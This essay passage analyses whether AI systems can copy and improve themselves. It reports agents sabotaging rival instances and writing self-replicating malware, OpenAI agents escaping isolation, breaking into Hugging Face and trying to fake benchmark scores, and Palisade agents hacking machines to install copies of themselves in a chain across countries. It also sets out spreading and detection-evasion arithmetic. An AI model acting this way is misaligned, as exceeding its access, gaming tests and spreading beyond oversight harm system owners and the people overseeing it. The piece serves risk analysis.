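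The agents received no direct order to multiply out of control, but the tasks made copying an obvious move. An agent that starts six instances when four would do may have misjudged the demand, or may be playing safe, as human engineers often do when a service must not fail. An agent that wanted to spread could also start six. Threatening an agent with termination tests self-preservation more directly, but it also gives the agent an explicit reason to copy itself. The findings support the conclusion that many agents overuse copying when copying is easy and the task gives them a motive, but they do not measure how often agents copy themselves in ordinary use.

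Shanghai AI Laboratory added a scenario with limited resources to the self-replication part of its February 2026 risk report. Scarcity helps to separate the explanations for copying, because extra copies then use resources that the service needs. A system that copies itself as a precaution, as an engineer might, should do so less when spare capacity runs out, while one that aims to multiply would keep copying at the expense of the service.

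### Rival agents and their malware

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test that produced self-replicating software that nobody had asked for. Each run used three instances of the same Claude model, working on separate virtual machines, which are simulated computers. Each instance had to translate the same program, on a fourth machine, into a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. The instances had four hours, and Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model.

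The three jobs were incompatible because the program could end up in only one language. All the models Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work. Anthropic describes some of this as increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware, but doesn't say how many runs it appeared in.

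The agents created the self-replicating malware as a tool, much as a person might release a computer virus. A script of that kind can reproduce and do damage, but it isn't a copy of the agent that wrote it. It has none of the model's weights and can't plan, negotiate or write another program. This is evidence that an agent may create a self-replicating program to achieve an unrelated goal, but it leaves open whether the agent would copy itself.

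The prompts suggested conflict only indirectly, by giving the agents goals that could not all be met. Anthropic based the set-up on something it had seen in real use but designed the test to produce a clash, and the agents' powers over the shared machine made sabotage easy. The results also differed greatly between models. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, while 98 per cent of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce, although in some of those runs one agent had locked the others out first.

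Some Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set them. Omohundro expected advanced systems to protect their goals, but the losers were quite capable and still gave theirs up under a rule the agents had just invented. An agent's assigned goal evidently competes with other tendencies it acquired in training, and those can lead it to stop as well as to escalate.

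The test also shows that instances with the same weights won't necessarily cooperate. The three instances differed only in their instructions and surroundings, yet they treated one another as enemies. An agent that copied its model but not its task could therefore create an opponent with the same abilities.

### The Hugging Face incident

A month earlier, in July, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during tests of hacking ability, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They reached the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and most of the activity came from an unreleased research model.

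OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at the company examining the episode. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

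OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use one specified flaw to break into a target program and retrieve hidden data as proof. The instructions said that other methods would not count. But the benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be beaten in the intended way, and many agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave one another messages, and some 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

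Nothing in the agents' instructions suggested attacking a company. They were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark scored their work so that they could fake a success. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several labels for each. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scoring system, 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login credentials, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. The researchers did not check these labels in detail.

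This behavior fits instrumental convergence well. The agents had a narrow goal, and they pursued it by seeking access, tools and information that would have been useful for almost any goal. Many had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help, but expected to find something valuable there. They often wrote that the attack was out of bounds, but this rarely stopped them. LeCun's claim that subgoals are weak drives looks doubtful for these agents when they had long budgets, impossible tasks and reduced safeguards.

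Agents repeatedly risked their own survival by volunteering for experiments that were likely to wreck their runs and would benefit only the others. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath". Many of the volunteers had seen an answer that they believed would disqualify them, so they thought their chances were already ruined. One that still had a very large budget reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

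An agent that can no longer reach its goal loses its instrumental reason to survive, so these sacrifices don't contradict Bostrom, but they show that self-preservation is less automatic than stories about AI suggest. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives a related exception, in which a weaker AI destroys itself so that a stronger one with the same goals can take over. But reasoning about how to raise their own scores doesn't explain why the agents in July often helped others whose tasks differed from theirs. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this help.

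Some agents arranged for their work to outlast them. About ten hours after starting the main message board, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. It sent the newcomer its notes and let it take over the research. This continued part of the agent, its task and what it had learned, but PHASEONE10841 didn't need to make a successor because OpenAI had already started the newcomer.

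Wijk and colleagues report no case of an agent copying itself or its weights. The attacking agents spread through Hugging Face's systems by gaining access to more machines, and their numbers grew because OpenAI launched more agents and more of these found the message board. The number of agents is therefore evidence of assisted copying followed by unsanctioned cooperation.

The absence of self-replication is only moderately informative. Wijk and colleagues ran twelve systematic searches of the transcripts for behaviour such as deception, joint projects and attempts to alert humans, but none for self-copying. A plan to copy the model might well have turned up anyway in the 70,000 messages and files, but AI agents did most of the reading, and Wijk and colleagues found those agents unreliable. The review also covered only the period up to 13 July, and intrusions into OpenAI's own systems continued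 after that.

The agents had little to gain from copying themselves either. Thousands of other instances were already running and would have helped them. ExploitGym scored each run separately, so an agent could not have raised its score by copying itself to another machine.

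## Whether AI systems can copy themselves

An AI agent with a good reason to copy itself may still be unable to do it. The main reason to expect that agents will be able to copy themselves is that copying an AI system is ordinary computer work. Someone has to move files, install software, start a server and pay for it, and many thousands of people do this for a living. An AI system that can do most of what people do with computers can therefore probably copy itself, provided it can access its own files and a suitable computer to put them on.

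This argument from competence assumes nothing about a machine's nature or goals, so the objections to Hillis and Omohundro don't apply to it. Its conclusion is more modest than theirs, because it is about what machines can do rather than what they tend to do. It also applies only to machines that are competent with computers. The software of Hawkins's Thousand Brains Project, for example, is close to what he means by intelligence, but it can't install a program.

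An AI agent that can do most computer tasks may still fail to copy itself, because copying takes a chain of steps and one failure can ruin the attempt. If the job has eight steps and an agent gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it completes the whole job in 43 per cent of attempts (0.9 to the power of 8). If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it completes the job in 92 per cent of attempts. An agent can therefore be good at every step but look poor at copying itself, and then improve very quickly as it gets slightly better at each step.

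### The four parts of the job

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a set of tests around this chain. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2025), in *RepliBench*, divide replication into four parts:

- Getting resources means obtaining computing power, and usually the money to pay for it.
- Obtaining the weights means getting the model's files out of wherever their owner keeps them.
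- Starting a copy means installing the model on the new machine and making it work.
- Keeping it running means holding on to the machine for a long time.

How hard each part is depends on the system. Obtaining the weights is trivial for an open-weight model, but a proprietary model would have to get its weights past its developer's security. However, a proprietary model running in its developer's data centre is already surrounded by the right chips and software, unlike an open-weight model on a desktop computer.

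### Tests of copying on instruction

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the first widely reported tests in December 2024. They used two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, Llama produced a separate working copy in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine of ten. The models also dealt with problems such as missing files and conflicting programs, and sometimes restarted the system to clear an error.

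The Fudan researchers told the models to copy themselves and gave them a harness for doing it. The models already had access to the files and the hardware, so only the third part of the job remained, which was starting a copy. A short script could have done the same copying, but the tests showed that a model could work out the steps itself and fix them when something went wrong.

In 2025 the Fudan group repeated the exercise with 32 open-weight models. Each agent had to log in to a separate container, an isolated environment that behaves much like another computer, using credentials the researchers supplied. It then had to move its weights and harness across, install any missing software and start the new model. The smaller models had 40 minutes and the larger ones two hours. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

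*RepliBench* covered all four parts. Black and colleagues concluded that the five models they tested did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves. The models could rent servers from cloud companies, write programs that spread by themselves, and get past simple security to extract model weights. They had trouble with the identity checks some providers require and with setting up copies that would keep running reliably.

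The best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on the hardest versions of 9. Each score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so an agent that fails a task 93 per cent of the time still scores 52 per cent. This measure suits a warning system, since a dangerous agent might be able to try again, but it makes the agent look more reliable than it is wherever a failed attempt would alert somebody.

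UK AISI acknowledges that passing all the separate tests would not prove that an agent could do the whole job either. One of its tasks comes closer to the full definition of self-replication. An agent must place copies of itself on a network of machines, and the test then checks whether a copy can carry out the same task.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores on the Institute's replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, and that the Institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously during its tests.

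### A break-in and a copy in one run

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, California, published what they believe was the first test in which an agent broke into a machine and then installed a complete copy of itself there. A Qwen model in the second Fudan study had copied itself in 70 per cent of attempts, but it already had access to the target machine.

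The Palisade agents received a prompt that named the target and told them to break in and install a model and its harness. Each target had a single flaw that the researchers had put there, and no defences behind it. An attempt counted as a success if the newly installed model answered requests. Some runs ended at once because the model refused the task, and Air and colleagues leave those out of their main figures. Counting refusals as failures gives lower ones:

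| Model | Whose weights it installed | Success when it did not refuse | Success over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% (9 of 124) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% (16 of 59) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 6% (2 of 36) | 6% (2 of 36) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 16% (6 of 37) | 14% (6 of 43) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% (29 of 36) | 72% (29 of 40) |
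| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% (12 of 82) |

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the rise from 6 to 81 per cent took nine months. Air and colleagues also recorded how far each run got. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but got the weights onto it in only eight. Opus 4.5 moved the weights in 32 of 37 runs, then usually failed to get the model working. Opus 4.6 moved them in 35 of 36 runs and had a working model in 29. All three models broke in easily, but the later ones were better at the tedious work of moving very large files and getting a model server to start, as one would expect from the argument from competence.

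Most press reports repeated the figure of 81 per cent, which doesn't measure self-replication. Opus 4.6 runs on Anthropic's servers and had no access to its own weights, so the researchers gave it the weights of a different model, Qwen3.5, to install. The new system would have had Qwen3.5's abilities, and Qwen3.5 succeeded in only 19 per cent of the runs it didn't refuse. Air and colleagues use the Claude and GPT results to estimate what open-weight models may be able to do once they catch up, which is reasonable.

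The Qwen models did copy themselves. In the most striking run, Air and colleagues gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. The model broke into a machine in the United States, installed its weights and harness there, passed on the prompt and started the copy. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the next copy did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention, and the researchers then stopped it.

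This meets the definition of self-replication, because the copies had what gave the original its abilities and could repeat the process. It reaches grade 3 on the scale set out earlier and meets most of grade 4. The copies gained access to new machines but didn't have to find them, because the researchers had arranged for the same name to lead each copy to its next target. The result also comes from a single chain of copies. If each copying step had the 33 per cent chance of success that this model had in the main test, three in a row would succeed about once in 27 attempts.

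In a more controlled version of the chain, Qwen3.5-122B refused in 327 of 421 runs at the third link. A copy inherits its parent's tendency to refuse along with its weights, so a line of copies can end when one of them refuses to continue. But refusals are weak protection. None of the 114 runs at the second link ended in a refusal, the refusals depended heavily on how the prompt described the task, and anyone with an open-weight model can train it not to refuse.

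Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes similar work from a few months later, a prototype computer virus by a second group of researchers, from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the company ServiceNow. The virus uses open-weight models to get into computers and then runs the models on those computers' own graphics chips, so it doesn't depend on a server that somebody could switch off. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls such viruses "self-sustaining".

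### Cheap devices in place of data centres

All these replicators need a machine with powerful chips, and such machines are scarce and mostly well guarded. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published "AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter", a study of whether a replicator could run on badly secured household devices. The "may" matters because the study consists of separate experiments that nobody has yet combined.

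For the first experiment, on hardware, the researchers bought 15 Android television boxes at about $55 each, connected them and split a model with 26 billion parameters across them. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the setup worked, at 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed an answer of 400 tokens takes 17 minutes, and a job that needs 100,000 tokens of reasoning and commands takes three days.

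In the second experiment, which tested spreading, the model GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated Android devices on a closed network in four of five trials. Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*, an investment newsletter, adds that it reached seven in the fifth. The devices had an access point that required no login, so the result is an upper limit, as the researchers say. They didn't test breaking into the devices because earlier work had already tested small models on that, according to *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a Russian news article whose title means "Anthropic warns".

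GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, is larger than the kind of model that might run on a television box. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.2 did the work of spreading, but the model placed on the devices was a smaller one. Like Opus 4.6, GLM-5.2 therefore did not copy itself. The smaller model could not be relied on to continue the spread, because models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps but struggled to complete the sequence.

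Press reports differ over which models completed it. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters story, says that "GLM-5.2 and stronger models" did. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* says that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model tested that did. Both can be right if the stronger models were proprietary. The Russian article also claims that small models can already spread like worms, carrying their own weights. That contradicts Anthropic's statement, which Saxton quotes: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

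A third experiment tested whether small models could cope with unfamiliar hardware. One with nine billion parameters got another small model running on eight of nine types of device. The researchers then had each instance of Qwen3.5-9B leave notes for the next about what had worked and what had failed. The success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to 84 per cent in later ones, although the model's weights never changed. An ordinary computer worm can't learn from earlier attempts in this way. The ability matters for spreading to household devices, which vary far more than data-centre servers.

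Anthropic forecast that if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026, and that small models able to carry their own weights will follow soon after. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a swarm of such replicators could be possible in six to twelve months. When Saxton wrote on 22 October, the forecast had ten weeks left to run and no published test had fulfilled it. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* notes that nobody had shown an AI spreading by itself across real household devices. Anthropic sells proprietary models and was warning about the risks of open-weight ones, so it would be good for someone with no stake in the matter to repeat the experiments.

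Saxton tried a simpler test at home. He put a model with one billion parameters on the small computer that controls his lights, and gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could operate. It followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and doesn't exist. One evening with one very small model proves little about models nine or 26 times its size. But a model that fits easily on a single cheap device is still far from able to complete a chain of eight steps.

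Even a successful replicator of this kind would have little computing power. By the estimate in the Russian article, a network the size of Kimwolf, a real network of more than two million hijacked devices, would have about as much computing power as 40 specialised AI chips. The recommended set-up for a single instance of Kimi K3 uses eight. Such a network could do little AI computation, but it could still be a serious nuisance and hard to clear up.

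### Obstacles outside the laboratory

The most common objection to the Palisade test is that its targets were too easy. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He expected much less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues largely agree. Their targets had no firewalls or intrusion detection, and kept login details where real systems seldom keep them. They think the main obstacle in practice would be finding vulnerable machines that have suitable chips and are reachable from the internet.

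This objection was stronger in May 2026 than it is now. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose systems nobody had weakened for them. Those agents did not install copies of themselves, and the Palisade agents that did faced no real defences, so neither case shows agents breaking through real defences and then copying themselves. But nothing in either case suggests that agents couldn't do both, and OpenAI's agents, whose break-in was harder, ran on a more advanced model than any in Palisade's test.

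O'Reilly also thinks a model that copied itself would be easy to notice, because it would have to send so much data, on the order of 100 gigabytes, through a company's network for every new machine. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, which would take about 16 minutes to send at one gigabit per second. Kimi K3 takes up one and a half terabytes, which would take more than three hours at the same speed.

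On most company networks he is surely right. But a model of that size can run only on machines with powerful AI chips, and people who own such machines move files of that size all the time, so the traffic is least suspicious where a copy could run. In some of Palisade's runs, the agents downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face instead of sending them across, though nobody had suggested it. The resulting copy is the same because the weights are identical.

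Smaller models are easier to hide and host. The one on Saxton's computer is a 768-megabyte file, less than a hundredth of the size of Qwen3.5-122B. The instructions and notes that make up the rest of an agent are even smaller, about 50 kilobytes in some popular harnesses. An agent could send those anywhere instantly, but without the weights, the new agent would still depend on whoever supplied the model. A replicator has to trade ability against ease of movement, but it gives up less ability as developers make smaller models more capable.

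An agent could rent machines legally instead of breaking into them, but it would have to pay. The Palisade team put the price of the single chip that runs Qwen3.6-27B at one to two dollars an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. Each copy would have to earn that much to keep running, and more to set up another. It would also need a means of payment and sometimes proof of identity. Albeu, an Albanian news site relaying a report by TechCrunch, lists these among the obstacles that researchers still consider important. They would do less to stop an agent that steals, since it pays nothing for the machines it hijacks. Anthropic's researchers also mention the possibility of "a model that scams people for compute credits".

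Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying might be more likely inside AI companies' own data centres, which are already built for running powerful models. An agent there would not have to pay for chips, the software is installed, large transfers are normal, and the weights are close by. This removes most of the obstacles to replication, and the rest depends on which permissions the agent has or can get. However, the company owns every machine and can turn it off, as engineers have done in the incidents so far. Switching off the original would not stop a copy that nobody had noticed.

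Some specialists think the subject is premature. One whom Page interviewed for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considers self-replicating AI less urgent for now than ransomware or stolen passwords. That ranking is hard to dispute for this year, but it is a weaker guide to next year's dangers, given how far one family of models advanced in nine months.

### When copies multiply and when they die out

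Making one copy is a much smaller feat than sustaining a population of them. In 2024, as Air and colleagues note, METR described "rogue replication" as a threat of its own, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. How quickly a copy acquires what it needs for another, and how long it evades shutdown, together determine whether the copies spread. Epidemiologists combine two similar quantities into a reproduction number, R, the average number of new cases that each case causes. For copies of an AI:

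```
R = how long a copy lasts / how long it takes to set up a new one

lasts 10 days, one new copy every 20 days:  R = 10 / 20 = 0.5
lasts 10 days, one new copy every 5 days:   R = 10 / 5  = 2
```

When R is below 1, copies disappear faster than they replace themselves. With an R of 0.5, a hundred copies would produce 50 more, those would produce 25, and the line would end after about 200 copies in total. When R is 2, each generation is twice the size of the last. If copies appear and disappear at steady average rates, 100 of them would shrink to about 5 after 60 days with an R of 0.5. With an R of 2, they would double every week and reach about 40,000 in the same time. Anthropic's researchers also expect that replicators on household devices might take days to double.

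Chance matters while there are few copies. With an R of 2, a line that begins with a single copy still has an even chance of dying out under the same assumptions, because someone may find that copy before it makes another. If there are ten copies in different places, the chance that all ten lines die out is about one in a thousand. So one failed escape is weak evidence that the next will fail.

Air and colleagues cite ten days as the typical time companies take to detect an intruder, and each replication in their tests took 30 to 60 minutes. A copy that runs for ten days has time for hundreds of attempts, so its R depends mostly on how many suitable targets it can find and how often it succeeds. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 27 per cent of all its runs. At that rate, a copy would have to find four suitable machines in those ten days to more than replace itself. Qwen3.5-122B, at the third link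 of the chain, succeeded in 6 of 421 runs, counting refusals as failures, and would need to find 71. Both numbers would be far higher against properly defended machines, and nobody has measured how many such machines an agent could find.

Palisade's own simulator leaves out that difficulty. It uses the success rates and copying times from the tests and assumes an endless supply of equally weak targets. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports a result of 13,000 copies for Opus within twelve hours, or a doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit. Another twelve hours at that pace would give 169 million copies, surely more than the number of reachable servers that could run the model, so the copies would run out of servers long before then.

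Keeping R below 1 for long enough would stop a population spread over many machines, even though, as several of the warnings stress, it has no single off switch. Finding copies sooner or leaving them fewer places to spread would lower R. After the Mirai botnet infected household devices in 2016, measures by internet providers cleared 92 per cent of it in 14 days, according to the Russian article. If no new infections replaced the losses, the average infection lasted about five and a half days. Removal at that speed would lower the R of the fast replicator in the example from 2 to 1.1, so it would still grow but would take five weeks to double instead of one.

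Securing the devices themselves would also lower R. If more than half of the suitable machines became safe, a copy would take more than twice as long to find its next one, and an R of 2 would fall below 1 even with no faster removal. Britain already forbids manufacturers to sell devices with a default password for similar reasons. Anthropic's researchers expect replicators to adapt to such measures, and their experiment with inherited notes gives this some support. A worm fails on a device it can't use, but an agent may try something else and pass what worked on to its copies, so R might rise again after defenders had pushed it below 1.

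## Whether AI systems can improve themselves

The instances of Qwen3.5-9B that learned from their predecessors' notes improved without any change to the model's weights. "Self-improvement" can refer to any of these changes:

- A system learns within a fixed design when it gains knowledge or skill but keeps the same way of learning. A chess program that practises against itself does this, and so does an agent that keeps notes.
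- A system rewrites its own code when it changes the program it runs on. For an AI agent, this usually means editing the harness, for example by adding a tool, while the weights stay as they are.
- A system designs a successor when it works out how to build a different and better system, such as a new model with its own weights.

Hawkins's definition of an intelligent machine includes learning, so such a machine improves itself in the modest sense of getting better at predicting. A dog also learns to predict better, without redesigning its brain. The dispute is about machines that change how they work or build better machines.

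### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that intelligence leads to self-improvement. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
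4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good welcomed the prospect. His paper opens with the claim that Good thought human survival depended on building such a machine early.

This argument links intelligence to self-improvement more closely than anything links it to self-replication. Designing a machine takes intelligence, whereas learning and predicting have nothing to do with making copies. But the link holds only for a machine that is intelligent in Good's very demanding sense. A machine that had learned only the shapes of coffee cups would meet Hawkins's definition without having learned any engineering. The argument also concerns only the ability to self-improve. A machine that could design a better one might never receive the chips to build it or, as Salib argues, might have a reason not to try.

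Good's step to "even better machines" is incomplete because he compares his machine with individual people, whereas large teams design modern AI models with the help of data centres and many earlier discoveries. A machine could be a better engineer than anyone alive and still achieve less than the company that made it. This may not matter much, because a company that has one such machine can start thousands of instances of it.

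The step from better machines to an intelligence explosion is much weaker, though Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, the successor designs one that is 5 per cent better, and the gain keeps halving. Every generation improves on the last, but no machine is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the original. An explosion requires the gains to continue and to come faster.

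### When improvement speeds up

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recast Good's explosion as a question about "cognitive reinvestment", in which intelligence goes into producing more intelligence. How fast the investment grows depends on how much each gain helps with further research and how much harder the next gain is to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a model by adapting a standard economic theory of innovation. In simplified form, with computing power and the number of human researchers held constant, it looks like this:

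```
growth rate of capability = constant × capability^(h − d)
```

Here h measures how much improvements in AI capability help with research, and d measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the two are equal, capability keeps doubling at the same pace. Each doubling takes less time than the last if h is larger, and more time if d is larger.

Suppose d is 0.5. Without AI's help, each doubling of capability would then cut the growth rate by 29 per cent, because researchers would have used up the easier ideas. If h is 0.7, AI more than makes up for this, and each doubling raises the growth rate by about 15 per cent (a factor of 2^0.2). If h is only 0.2, each doubling still lowers the growth rate by about 19 per cent (a factor of 2^−0.3).

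These changes compound. After ten doublings, the growth rate is four times as high in one case (2 to the power 2) and an eighth as high in the other (2 to the power −3):

| h − d | Doubling time at the start | Doubling time after ten doublings | Time the ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 months | 3 months | about 5 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.3 | 12 months | 96 months | about 34 years |

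AI contributes to research in all three cases, so evidence that it contributes isn't enough to identify the real one. The cases also look alike at first. After one doubling, the doubling time would be about ten and a half months in the fastest case and nearly fifteen in the slowest, and noisy measurements could easily hide that difference.

The model also separates two things that people call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Progress could still slow down if each successor were harder to build than the last. Conversely, each gain could make the next one easier while people still did part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any increase in staff or computing power.

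### Hawkins on knowledge that takes time

In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins denies that an intelligence explosion can happen. He argues that a better design only makes a machine better at learning, and that the machine must still acquire knowledge, usually by interacting with the world. To learn how common planets are around other stars, astronomers had to build a new kind of telescope and collect data for several years, and no amount of thinking could have replaced that work. Likewise, reading a book about making computer chips doesn't prepare someone to run a chip factory, because it takes years of practice to learn how things go wrong. A machine that thinks a million times faster than a person therefore can't learn a million times faster. Hawkins makes a partial exception for fields such as mathematics.

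AI research resembles his exception more than it does astronomy. Researchers change a program, train a model and measure the result, all inside a computer. Developers can also copy one instance's trained weights into every other instance. If one spends a month learning to fly a helicopter in a simulator, the others don't need to practise, whereas every human pilot does. A thousand instances could also practise different skills at the same time.

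But copies don't remove every delay. A thousand astronomers would still have to wait for a planet to complete its orbit, and a large training run takes weeks or months even if a very capable system planned it. Better AI also needs better chips, which come from factories, Hawkins's own example. He seems right that the need to interact with the physical world limits how fast AI can improve, but this doesn't show that the limit is close to the present pace.

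Hawkins also argues that no machine could surpass people at everything, because human skills are too numerous and whoever makes a discovery by experiment knows about it before any machine does. This is a fair objection to Good's definition, which requires superiority at every intellectual activity. But an intelligence explosion would only require a machine to excel at designing AI. The machine would not need the other knowledge Hawkins mentions, such as the architecture of every city.

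### Thorstad on growth

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that machines may approach human intelligence but doubts that their intelligence would then grow faster and faster until they were as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. To show how much this view assumes, he cites a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Growth of this kind has misled forecasters before. A well-known 1960 model of world population, fitted to a period of accelerating growth, implied that the population would become infinite by 2026.

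Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold. He compares this to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are gone. An intelligent machine would face the same difficulty, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

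This is good evidence that d is greater than zero, but the outcome also depends on h. Chips kept improving exponentially throughout the period Thorstad cites because companies kept putting more people and money into the research. If better AI can supply that extra research effort, progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find. Thorstad's examples can't settle whether it will, because a better drug doesn't help invent the next drug nearly as much as better AI could help improve AI.

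He also points out that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction. But whether the chess and Go gains count as linear depends on the scale. They are measured in Elo ratings, where every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a program whose rating rises steadily is improving its odds exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem because their test for self-sustaining acceleration gives the same answer whether they measure capability by Elo rating or by odds.

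Thorstad's replies to the defenders of an intelligence explosion are more convincing. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that increases in intelligence always bring proportional increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. In support, he observed that the difference in intelligence between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, but the difference in what they could design was enormous. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer, which would mean that greater intelligence doesn't always bring greater skill at design.

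Bostrom models a system's rate of improvement as the effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it, and he offers reasons to expect the difficulty to stay low. For example, an AI trained on a small collection of texts might improve quickly if its developers gave it the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that such gains are plausible but says they give no reason to expect many further stages of growth, since a system can gain from reading the library for the first time only once.

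His argument makes an increase of many orders of magnitude look unlikely on present evidence. It is weaker against a shorter burst of improvement, and he concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. An AI that became ten times better at research within two years and then levelled off would not be a singularity, but it would still alarm many people.

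### The slowest part

Thorstad uses simple arithmetic to show how one step that can't be sped up can limit the speed of a whole job, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If nine-tenths of a job becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole job goes only ten times faster. If half the job can't go any faster, even an infinitely fast AI would only double the speed.

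In AI research, the most likely obstacle to self-improvement is a shortage of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of its products. The rest went into experiments and similar work. A company that replaced a thousand researchers with a million AI ones would have no more chips for experiments than before, so most of the new researchers might spend their time waiting. But they might use the chips more efficiently by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones. Economists have tried to estimate how far good researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but their results so far are inconclusive.

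Small experiments may be misleading too. There is evidence that many of the best algorithmic discoveries help mainly when developers train models on a very large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

```
capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T
```

A stands for the quality of the algorithms and T for the computing power used in training. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A again, to 1,000, does not increase capability further until someone builds a larger data centre. If AI development works like this, progress from automated research would be fast at first and then stall. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected data centres to keep growing and looked for algorithms that would work in them. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for other kinds of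 algorithms and find them.

Better AI can also loosen the limit by earning money to buy more chips. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and the companies building it expect to profit from more capable models. This feedback loop depends on customers, investors, power stations and chip factories, so it is slower than a software-only loop, and people make decisions at nearly every stage.

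### Programs that rewrite themselves

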